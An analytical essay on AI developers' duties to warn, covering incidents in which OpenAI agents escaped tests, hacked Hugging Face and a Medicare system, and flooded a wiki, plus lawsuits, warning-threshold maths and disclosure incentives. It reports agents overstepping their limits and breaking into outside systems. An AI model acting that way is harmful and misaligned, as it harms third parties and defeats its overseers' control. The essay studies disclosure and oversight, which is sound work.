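Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search old logs. That search covers about 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day. By early October OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Most of these incidents do not appear in the table.

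The search goes back only to November 2025, so it will not find earlier incidents. Other developers may have searched less or not at all. Orr said that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none. This is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic's logs are complete and its search was thorough, and the committee could not check either for itself. OpenAI appears most often in the table partly because its agents caused serious incidents, but also because it searched hard and victims, researchers and a parliament forced details to be made public.

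The same problem would distort any average of the delay before discovery. An undiscovered incident has no discovery date, so the calculation omits it, even though its delay is already longer than most of those on record. The average for known incidents will therefore usually be too short. It may even rise as developers get better at searching, because they will find more old cases.

Developers also choose what to publish about the incidents they find. Common Dreams quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute responding to the Hugging Face attack: "We cannot rely on hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information". The dispute that followed in California shows how much a company's public account can differ from its answers to investigators.

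### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

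Accounts differ on what the figure of 80 counts. Bonta, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", while the legal reporter Grande (2026) refers to at least 80 other cyber incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) more carefully describes them as losses of control that the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent might get out of its test without entering anyone else's system, so the figure does not show how many victims went without a warning. One loss of control can also affect several organisations, which may be why OpenAI had notified more than 100.

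The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code concerns public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community. Neither law deals with incident reporting. SB 53 does, but it probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

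Bonta presents OpenAI's silence mainly as part of an alleged deception. He argues that the company assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says the full extent of its violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency" (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If he wins on this ground, developers will have reason to make sure their public statements about their tests match their logs. But he could win without the court finding that a developer must report each escape, and a developer that had made no claims about its tests would be harder to sue this way.

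The complaint also states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the company's own alert of 19 July. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI at first saw no connection between the alert and Hugging Face, and confirmed one only with the help of Hugging Face's evidence.

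California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted every loss of control as one violation, the two companies would owe a total of $400,000 for 80 of them, less than OpenAI says it spends on its log search in a day. The court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI monitors and reports its tests would probably affect it far more than the penalties.

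OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face attack and to a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. In October he had said that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations. The reports are unusually detailed, and private notices may have reached every victim, but neither fact explains why the public figure was lower than the one OpenAI gave the state. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. No court has ruled on these allegations.

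A group of 15 states is also pressing OpenAI for an account of the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### When a contractor runs the test

Developers often pay outside firms to test their models, or let government institutes do so. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two such partners, the security company Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute, had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. The blogger Simon Willison wrote that he had to create a label for accidental cyberattacks to keep track of them all.

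Irregular meant to run its test without internet access but set it up wrongly. The exercise's invented target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked that website, according to the passage of OpenAI's post that Willison (2026) quotes. Incidents involving Meta's and Google's models also occurred during Irregular's tests. Little else is known about these incidents, though NPR reports that Meta has acknowledged its systems hacked into places they should not have.

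In such a case the contractor usually has the logs and knows which address the model attacked. The developer knows the model and may have seen it do the same thing elsewhere. The website's owner may know only that something is wrong, or may not have noticed anything.

The contractor should normally warn the owner, because it can do so soonest and its own mistake made the break-in possible. If it has to ask the developer first, two companies' lawyers will review the warning before anyone can repair the website. The *Restatement*'s rule on people who discover they have created a danger also fits the contractor well, since the contractor set up the test.

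Leaving the warning entirely to the contractor would be risky, because its income depends on a few large developers and its contract may forbid it to discuss their unreleased models. The developer should check within a day or so that the site's owner has been warned, and warn the owner itself if not. The developer and contractor can agree to this in their contract before the first test, along with a clause allowing warnings to victims despite any duty of confidentiality. The owner can search its logs and change its passwords without knowing which unreleased model attacked the site.

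A contractor that works for several developers should also warn its other clients if a mistake in its set-up lets one company's model onto the internet. The same mistake may affect their tests, and only the contractor can see the connection. It can tell them to pause testing without naming the first client. After its own disclosure, Anthropic told The Washington Post (2026) that the industry needs stronger, shared standards for building and securing test environments. Those standards could include a rule on who must warn the other clients.

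When a test by the AI Security Institute goes wrong, one part of the British government knows immediately, but the police, the national cyber security agency and the owner of the damaged system may not. The institute therefore needs to warn the owner, just as a private contractor would.

### Near misses

Some escapes harm nobody outside the company. In these near misses there is no victim to warn, so it is less clear who should be told.

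The "wiki incident" came close to being such a case. OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published an account on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged it and promised rules for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

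The wiki's owner was entitled to know where the 17,000 strange posts had come from, even though the site was dormant and the disruption probably affected few people. Other developers could also have used the information to check whether their own agents were writing to outside sites.

A duty to report every near miss would overwhelm officials with reports, just as a duty to report every alarming test result would. If a developer's software flagged one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, mostly about attempts that the safeguards had stopped.

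A workable rule could depend on how far the agent got. If it entered or altered someone else's system, the developer should tell the owner, even if the damage seems small, because the owner can judge it better. If the agent got out of its test but touched nothing that belonged to anyone else, the developer should report the escape in confidence to a regulator and tell the maker of any faulty software. The developer could include the total number of attempts that the safeguards blocked in a regular report.

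On 6 July, a day after OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system, it told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software that the agents had used. Companies usually report software flaws to the maker, but there was no equivalent custom of telling a regulator about the takeover. If OpenAI had also told a regulator that day, officials would have had only until the next morning to ask whether it was safe to resume the tests, but they would have had five days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

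## How sure a developer should be before it warns

A developer that sees a threat in a chat or an alarming test result can only estimate how likely it is that someone is in danger, unlike when its logs record a break-in. Developers' policies describe the likelihood they require with words such as "credible", which two careful reviewers may understand differently. A short formula can show where the reviewers disagree.

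### A threshold from four estimates

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, q the chance that a warning averts the harm if it is, B the harm averted and C the cost of a false alarm. The expected benefit of a warning is p × q × B, because a warning helps only if the danger is real and the recipient manages to stop it. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C. The developer should warn when the benefit is larger:

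pqB > (1 − p)C

Collecting the terms in p gives the reporting threshold:

p > C / (qB + C)

Suppose that preventing a killing matters 99 times as much as avoiding one mistaken police visit, so B = 99 and C = 1. If warnings always worked (q = 1), the threshold would be 1/(99 + 1), or 1 per cent. If they worked one time in ten (q = 0.1), it would be 1/(9.9 + 1), or about 9 per cent. A developer needs stronger evidence when a warning is less likely to work, because a mistaken visit does the same harm to a harmless person while the warnings prevent fewer killings.

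The ratio of 99 is a moral judgment, and many people would choose a much higher one. If the ratio is 1,000 and one warning in ten works, the threshold falls back to 1 per cent.

In the earlier example of the fitness app, a reviewer put the chance that the man would attack his former business partner at one in twenty. With B = 99, the developer should warn someone if the warning has at least a 19 per cent chance of preventing the attack. A call to the former partner might well meet that threshold, since she can change her routine and tell the police what she knows about him, but a report to a police force that has no way of finding him might not.

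OpenAI's old standard required a risk to be imminent as well as credible, but the formula has no separate term for imminence. An attack that is months away is harder to predict, which lowers p, but the police or a doctor would have longer to act, which may raise q.

The formula compares warning with doing nothing. If closing the account or showing the user a crisis line would prevent some of the harm, B should include only the harm that would remain. The formula also assumes that a warning does no damage when the danger is real. But a police visit can provoke a violent man, and public warnings often do damage even then.

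### Rare dangers and false flags

Intuition is a poor guide to p when the danger is very rare. Suppose a developer has 1.2 billion users, 120 of whom are planning a killing. Its software flags 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other users. Even software this accurate would correctly flag about 108 users and wrongly flag about 12,000, so fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged users would be planning a killing.

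Now suppose that human reviewers keep 90 per cent of the real flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones. About 97 real flags and 120 false ones remain, so 45 per cent are real. Multiplying odds gives the same answer. Before any flag, the odds that a user is a planner are about one to 10 million. The software is 90,000 times as likely to flag a planner as another user (0.9 ÷ 0.00001), and reviewers are 90 times as likely to keep a real flag as a false one (0.9 ÷ 0.01). Multiplying the three figures gives odds of 0.81 to one, or a probability of 45 per cent.

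If warnings work one time in ten, sending the police all 12,108 flags would prevent about 11 killings, a benefit of 1,069 on the scale above, against a harm of 12,000. Sending only the reviewed cases would prevent about 10 killings, a benefit of 962, against a harm of 120. Review would therefore prevent about one fewer killing but spare nearly 12,000 people a visit from the police.

These inputs are invented, and nobody knows how many users are planning a killing. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption while the others stay the same.

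| Changed assumption | Real cases referred | False positives | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 120 | 45% |
| 12 users are planning a killing | 10 | 120 | 7.5% |
| 1,200 users are planning a killing | 972 | 120 | 89% |
| Software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 1,200 | 7.5% |
| Software wrongly flags 1 in a million | 97 | 12 | 89% |
| Reviewers keep 10% of false flags | 97 | 1,200 | 7.5% |
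| Software catches 50% of planners | 54 | 120 | 31% |
| Reviewers keep 50% of real flags | 54 | 120 | 31% |

A share of 7.5 per cent would justify a referral if warnings always worked, but not if they worked one time in ten. Missing more planners has less effect on the share, but leaves 66 unreported instead of 23.

The assumption about reviewers is probably the most optimistic. Reviewers read the same text that the software flagged, so a realistic short story that misled the software may mislead them too. For the same reason, repeated flags of one kind are far from independent pieces of evidence. According to a lawsuit that VOX-Pol describes, Google flagged the account of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025, 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. A reviewer could learn more from a complaint by somebody who knows the user than from another ten flags.

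### How often attackers reveal their plans

Software can catch 90 per cent of people planning attacks only if nearly all of them tell the chatbot something. Research on earlier attackers gives some reason to doubt that they would. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. It found that 79 of them, or 46.5 per cent, had told someone beforehand that they intended harm. Only 35 had specifically threatened a shooting. Most of the 79 had spoken in person, and ten had revealed their intentions online. Among those who attacked primary or secondary schools, however, 12 of 13 had given some warning.

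The data come from public records, which miss remarks that nobody repeated to a journalist or the police, and they end before chatbots became common. People may tell a chatbot things they would never post, so developers might see more warnings than these figures suggest. But a warning can also come too late. Robert Bowers revealed his intention online only about a minute before he attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*.

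A developer also needs to know what share of people who make threats go on to attack. Peterson and colleagues could not calculate this because they studied only attackers. American schools have better data, because many use teams of staff to assess pupils' threats. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026) covers 14,126 cases in Florida. An attack followed in 1,533 of them, or 10.9 per cent, but only 38 involved a serious injury. About a third of the threats that the teams judged serious led to an attack, compared with fewer than a tenth of those they judged transient. The University of Virginia reported that, in a study of 1,865 threats in Virginia, pupils tried to carry out 3.3 per cent, and threats that staff had classed as serious were 12 times as likely to be carried out.

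These results support human review, but the teams could talk to the pupil, parents and teachers, which a chat reviewer cannot do. The teams also acted on what they learned, which may partly explain the low number of serious injuries. The Florida rate of one attack in nine cases cannot be applied to chatbot users, because someone at the school had already found each threat worrying enough to assess.

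A review by CNA (2026), an American research organisation, describes 234 attempts at violence in 166 schools, of which 57, or about a quarter, were averted. This is the best available figure on whether intervention works, but it is not an estimate of q because it leaves out pupils whom a conversation or a search dissuaded from making an attempt.

Most people who make threats are neither joking nor intending to act. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* examined 77 adolescents who had threatened a school massacre. According to their files, three had meant it as a joke and 14 had a clear intention to carry out the threat, while 46 had made no preparations. A reviewer who treats every threat as either a joke or a plan to kill will misjudge most of the people in between, who may need help more than a police visit.

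### Whether a duty to warn costs lives

In *Tarasoff*, Justice Clark thought a duty to warn would make patients conceal their violent thoughts, and the majority disagreed. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) tested this by comparing American states that introduced such laws at different times. It estimated that mandatory laws increased the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent, which supports Clark's prediction if the estimate is right.

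In his doctoral dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, Edwards (2011) used death certificates from 1981 to 2003 to compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law. He accounted for national changes, existing trends in each state, and influences such as unemployment and police spending. The estimated effect was larger when he left out killings by strangers, as expected if the laws mainly affect threats against identifiable people. He found little sign of a similar effect on manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, so a general crime wave is a less likely explanation. Laws that only allowed therapists to warn had no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that they are harmless.

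The size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If the American share were similar and the laws affected only those patients, the patients would have to commit 50 per cent more homicides to raise the total by 5 per cent. The effect on each patient could have been smaller if the laws also kept many dangerous people out of treatment, but Edwards could not tell which explanation was right. Many states passed their laws in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was changing homicide rates, and good data on its use are scarce. This type of comparison can also mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect grows over time.

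Surveys offer some evidence that patients became more guarded. In one that Edwards cites, 60 per cent of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. He warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to be rid of the liability.

The finding applies only partly to chatbots. Therapy may prevent violence, so patients who avoid it lose that protection. If talking to a chatbot does nothing to calm a dangerous user, the public loses only the chance to detect him when he stops confiding in it. But a chatbot might persuade some users to see a doctor, and it could not do so if they stopped confiding in it. Users could also switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no developer would see their messages. The study is therefore a reason to measure how users react to a referral policy and to be wary of making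 every referral compulsory.

### When too many warnings bury the real ones

Dangerous users might also escape because the police receive too many reports. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem for banks, which must report suspicious payments, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). In his model, a bank sees a strong or a weak sign of money laundering and decides whether to file a report. The government fines it for missing a case but not for reporting an innocent customer. A moderate fine makes the bank report only the strong signs. A very large fine makes it report everything, so its reports don't help the government choose which customers to investigate.

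Suppose 10 per cent of payments are criminal and the sign is right 80 per cent of the time. If the bank reports only payments with a strong sign, 31 per cent of its reports concern real crimes. If it reports every payment, the figure falls to 10 per cent. Each unnecessary report also makes the others less useful, while the bank that files it loses nothing. Takáts therefore suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

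American data fit the model but do not prove it, and Takáts called the evidence scattered. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out cases where a report helped convict someone of a more serious crime.

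But pressure on banks does not have to produce useless warnings. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

A developer can send the police a user's actual messages, whereas the banks in Takáts's model can only say that something looks suspicious. The police can then do some of the sorting themselves, though every bad report still takes an officer's time. Takáts's warning would apply most directly if courts made developers pay for missed attackers but not for mistaken referrals. Mandatory reporting can involve large numbers of people. MDedge reports that a New York law requiring mental health professionals to report people "likely"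 to do harm put about 75,000 people in a database.

### What a false positive costs

The man in South Korea who said he was joking came to no harm when police searched his flat, but armed officers who expect an attacker can misread a frightened person's movements and kill them. An average value for C should include the small chance of such a death.

A mistaken report can harm innocent people for years, even if they never meet an armed officer. In February 2021 a San Francisco father, Mark, photographed his toddler's genital swelling to track it. A nurse then asked the family to send photographs for the doctor before a video appointment. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) recounts that Google's software classed Mark's pictures as abuse. Google closed his account, and he lost his phone plan and nearly a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, according to The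 Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. The digital rights group EFF says the police quickly cleared him and a Houston father in a similar case. Google's own review had failed to correct the error, and the company refused to restore Mark's account even after he showed that the police had found no crime.

These two cases show that human review can fail when the reviewer lacks context, here a medical problem, but they are too few to show how often this happens. Interpreting a threat in a chat depends at least as much on context. A mistake there would usually be harder to correct, because Mark could produce medical records, whereas a user who says he was joking has little to show the police.

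Schools also punish many pupils whose threats come to nothing. In the Virginia study, pupils tried to carry out only 62 threats, but schools suspended pupils in 805 cases, or 43 per cent, according to the National Institute of Justice. Some of those suspensions were reasonable, since a threat can frighten people even if the pupil never means to act.

Warnings may do the most harm to people in mental distress. Peterson and colleagues found that mass shooters who had received counselling or been suicidal were more likely to have revealed their plans, and suggest that such remarks may be a cry for help. Criminal charges could worsen the person's crisis and discourage others from speaking up. For a suicidal teenager who fantasises about violence, a call from a crisis team may have both a higher q and a lower C than a police visit.

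False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Software that learned mainly from standard English might misread slang, song lyrics or a clumsy translation. If it wrongly flags speakers of one dialect twice as often as other users, harmless people in that group will be twice as likely to face the police, and some may have more to fear from the visit. Developers should measure false positives by language and country, but they should not use a person's group to decide whom to report. In the Florida study, the odds of an attack were 1.26 times as high for Black pupils and 1.8 times as high for pupils who received free or reduced-price school meals. The differences between threats were far larger, with odds about 12 to 13 times as high when staff had judged a threat serious as in cases that involved no threat. A reviewer learns almost nothing about an individual from a group difference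 that multiplies a one-in-10-million chance by 1.8.

### Privacy against safety

Defenders of privacy can object that the formula counts only the people a developer reports, while the policy affects all 1.2 billion users. Some will avoid asking about a violent dream, an abusive husband or a novel's murder scene, and a person who thinks aloud about revenge may need to do so to give it up. In the example above, referring the reviewed cases had a net benefit of 842. If each user lost one-millionth as much as the victim of a false alarm, the total loss would be 1,200, and the policy would do more harm than good even though every referral passed the test. Governments could also extend a system that reports killers so that it covers protesters or women seeking abortions, and users cannot easily tell when that has happened.

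Supporters of more referrals can answer that the developer already scans the conversations and has employees read the worst of them. Sending six messages to the police adds little to that intrusion, and the person who may die never consented to the risk. The developer may also be the only one who knows about the threat. If a decent stranger who overheard it would call the police, a company should not need much more certainty to do the same. Its estimate of p may also be too low, because the police may know things that the developer doesn't, such as that the user owns guns or has attacked someone before.

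Much of this dispute depends on how users react. If most barely notice the referrals, the safety argument is very strong for users who name a victim and describe a way to kill. If millions become guarded, the argument weakens, because the developer loses conversations that might have led to help or to a timely warning. Nobody has published a good estimate of either effect for chatbots. But forwarding unreviewed flags is not justified even if safety is given great weight, and people who care strongly about privacy would still find it hard to object to a call about a named woman whose address the user has just looked up.

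### Capabilities without a track record

Developers cannot estimate p for a dangerous capability by counting earlier cases, because there is no record of how often many similar models helped people make, for example, a nerve agent. They can still ask whether p is above the threshold. Suppose a confidential notice to a security agency does 1 unit of harm if it is mistaken, the possible harm from the capability is 10,000 units, and the notice has a 5 per cent chance of preventing it. The threshold is then 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent. Testers who cannot say whether p is 3 per cent or 30 per cent probably do not need to settle this before they send the notice, since both figures are far above the threshold.

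This reasoning can justify a warning about any far-fetched danger if the imagined harm is large enough. The developer should therefore be able to point to a result that raised its estimate of the risk, such as a model completing steps that earlier models could not. Otherwise officials will receive a notice about every new model and learn to ignore these notices.

Waiting for proof avoids most false alarms but uses up time in which a warning could help. Suppose testers see a 10 per cent chance that a model can guide an amateur through making a toxin, and three more months of tests would settle the matter. With B = 99 and C = 1, a warning today that has a 50 per cent chance of working is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 99 − 0.9 × 1, or 4.05. If the chance of working falls to 10 per cent during the tests, waiting is worth only 0.1 × 0.1 × 99, or 0.99. If it falls only to 45 per cent, waiting is worth 4.46,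 which is better than warning today. The developer should therefore consider how quickly a warning's chance of working is falling, as well as how uncertain the danger is.

A developer that reports on reasonable belief warns once the evidence would persuade a competent outsider that the capability is probably, or at least quite possibly, real. New York's incident law uses a similar test to start its reporting deadline. The standard suits warnings to people who would have to spend a lot in response, such as a hospital that would have to replace equipment, because they can fairly ask for evidence first.

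"Cannot rule out", the phrase OpenAI used about Astra, sets a much lower standard, and how low depends on how good the tests are. A developer that tests poorly can rule out almost nothing, so it might issue the same warning about every model. Being unable to rule out a danger is reason enough to add safeguards or to tell an agency in confidence. A developer that asks more of the people it warns should also give a range for p and name the result that would settle the question.

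### Confidential and public warnings

Attackers read public warnings, so a true warning can do harm by informing or encouraging them. Let A be this harm. The developer should then warn when p is greater than C/(qB − A + C), provided qB is larger than A.

With B = 99, C = 1 and q = 0.1, the threshold for a confidential warning that never reaches attackers is about 9 per cent. If publishing the warning raised A to 5, the threshold would rise to 17 per cent. If publication also made a false alarm five times as harmful, by alarming thousands of people who could do nothing, the threshold would be about 51 per cent. If A were 12, the developer should not publish even if it were certain, because the announcement would help attackers more than defenders.

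Details that would help criminals if published can help a security agency or an antidote maker prepare, so a developer can warn these recipients privately, sooner and in more detail than it could warn the public. However, outsiders cannot see whether the recipient of a private warning acted on it.

For some dangers, publishing is the better choice even when certainty is fairly low. People can avoid a scam only if they hear about it, so a public warning may have a much higher q than a private one. Once attackers know the method, A also shrinks.

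### Warning in stages

A developer that is not sure enough to issue a full warning can send a provisional notice covering what it has seen, how sure it is, what the recipient should do now and when the next message will come. The recipient's first steps should be easy to reverse. For example, after a provisional notice about a hacking capability, a power company might check its backups but put off replacing its control systems until tests of the capability are complete.

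Staged warnings work less well when they concern a user rather than a model, because the police may keep the user's name on file even after the developer withdraws its report, while an agency can discard a mistaken notice about a model. When there is time, the early stages should therefore happen inside the company. A second reviewer should read the conversation, a threat specialist should give an opinion without learning the user's name, and staff should preserve the messages. If the user may attack tonight, staff should call the police before doing any of this.

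One named person should make the decision, with a deputy for nights and holidays. A committee can postpone a hard case until its next meeting, and each member can assume that somebody else has made the call. The decision-maker should record the reasons before anyone knows the outcome. For the man in the fitness app, the entry might read:

> We estimate the chance of an attack at about 5 per cent, above the 3.3 per cent threshold for referral. A police visit has about a 30 per cent chance of preventing it, because the user has named the woman he might attack and the police can find them both. We will refer the case today and send only the messages about her. One reviewer disagreed because the user has set no date. We will ask the police for the outcome in two weeks.

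If the company records its estimates, someone who disagrees with a decision can say which number is wrong. A year later, the company can check, in the cases where it learned what happened, whether about one in twenty of the users it rated at 5 per cent turned out to be dangerous. It should keep the same record when it decides not to warn, because otherwise it can't study the cases where it should have warned and didn't.

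If a warning proves wrong, the developer should tell everyone who received it, ask them to correct or delete their records, and restore the user's account unless the user broke another rule. Google did not do that for Mark.

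## Why companies stay silent, and what changes their incentives

Warning others costs a developer money, and the people harmed by its silence may be strangers who never learn what it knew. Silence can therefore be cheaper for the developer even when the danger is almost certain. A developer that considered only the harm to victims and to wrongly reported users would warn whenever the evidence passed its threshold.

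Let W be what a warning costs the company now, in lost sales, delayed releases and legal fees. Let L be what the company loses if it says nothing and the matter later comes out, and d the chance that it does. Silence then costs d × L on average, so it pays when

d < W / L

Suppose, for illustration, that W is $50 million and L is $200 million. A company then expects to lose less money by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 25 per cent. This example helps show which changes to the law would matter.

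### What a fine adds

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

Adding $1 million to L lowers the break-even chance from 25 per cent to 24.9 per cent. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million, which legislators reduced. Adding $10 million would have lowered the break-even chance only to 23.8 per cent. The stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The limits were 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation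 and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for intentional or negligent breaches. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

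The table adds each maximum penalty to the $200 million that silence would cost anyway. It assumes that the model cost $1 billion in computing power.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Silence pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | – | 25% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 24.9% |
| SB 53, earlier version | $10 million | 23.8% |
| Vetoed bill, first violation | $100 million | 16.7% |
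| Vetoed bill, later violation | $300 million | 10% |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 3.6% |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, the break-even in the last row would be 15.6 per cent. A fine also has no effect when the law does not require a report. SB 53 probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so even a $1 billion penalty for unreported incidents would have given OpenAI no reason to report it.

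California's penalties may soon be tested. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without assigning the risk tiers that its own framework promised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI is confident it complied. If the state proved three violations and won the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

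### Customers, releases and share sales

If a developer discloses that its model gives advice on poisons, deployers may switch to a competitor that has said nothing about the same fault in its own model. A warning before launch may also lead officials to ask for more tests, which could give a rival several months' lead. These are plausible reasons for silence, but it is much harder to show that they influenced a particular decision.

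The Medicare breach shows how hard it is to prove a commercial motive for delay. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and told Services Australia on 10 September. These dates are consistent with OpenAI holding back bad news until after the launch, but also with a slow investigation by people who had nothing to do with Astra. The only documented reason for the delay comes from Jason Kwon, who said OpenAI wanted more facts first. He had an interest in giving an innocent explanation, so his account does not rule out a commercial motive. An internal message linking the disclosure to the launch would be much stronger evidence of that motive than the dates are.

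A planned sale of shares gives an AI developer reasons both to stay silent and to warn. A warning just before the sale could lower the share price, but American securities law lets investors sue if the documents for a public offering leave out an important fact. No known document shows that a share sale delayed an AI developer's warning.

Commercial pressure can also affect the employees who raise concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from the timing who is right, but colleagues may become more cautious about raising concerns either way.

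### Words that come back in court

The legal pressures are better documented. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general used the company's own admissions about its escaped agents and the Hugging Face attack. The state needed this information, and OpenAI may have had little choice about providing it, but other developers' lawyers will have noticed that the state then used it against the company.

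In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure taken after an injury, including a new warning, to prove that the company was negligent beforehand. This protection doesn't cover the test results that led to the warning. It also doesn't help against people the model harms later, who can argue that the company already knew of the danger.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, so companies can use it to keep some discussions out of court. It does not protect the underlying facts, but a company may try to bring an investigation under privilege by having its lawyers hire the investigators. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often restricted what investigators wrote down and who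 could read it, and sometimes asked for no written report. If AI developers' lawyers do the same, engineers may never receive a document clear enough to base a warning on.

Reporting a user can also expose a company to lawsuits. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column on the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Korean lawyer Jeong (정, 2026) considers how South Korean law would apply. No statute there requires a private platform to report users who plot ordinary violent crimes. If a company voluntarily gives a conversation to investigators, it may have to prove that somebody's life or safety was in urgent danger. It therefore risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly argued for fewer referrals on privacy grounds, which is evidence that privacy affected the discussion, but not that fear of a lawsuit did.

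A customer's contract may also require the developer to keep all security problems confidential, including those that affect other people. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could override the duty to report an incident to California.

### Looking worse than a silent rival

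A developer that looks for its failures and publishes them, as OpenAI did with some of its escaped agents, can seem more dangerous than one that publishes nothing. Developers that announce dangerous capabilities face suspicion that they are exaggerating, as Anthropic did when critics called its reports advertising.

Regular incident reporting was still unusual among AI companies when SB 53 was about to take effect. CalMatters reported that a Stanford group had studied 13 companies and found that only three did it. The group's transparency scores for AI companies had also fallen over the previous year. These findings are consistent with companies staying silent to protect their reputations, but a company might also publish no reports because it has no staff to write them or has found no incidents.

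### Why it can be safer not to look

A company cannot warn of a danger it has not found. If courts base liability on what a company knew, finding a danger exposes it to liability. Jeong describes the paradox that a company that screens conversations may bear more responsibility than one that saw nothing.

Suppose monitoring costs a company $10 million a year and has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious danger. Warning people about it costs another $50 million. Monitoring and warning together then cost an average of 10 + 0.2 × 50, or $20 million a year. If the company does not monitor, any serious danger has a 30 per cent chance of becoming public, and the company then pays only $60 million because nobody can prove that it knew. Not monitoring therefore costs an average of 0.2 × 0.3 × 60, or $3.6 million a year.

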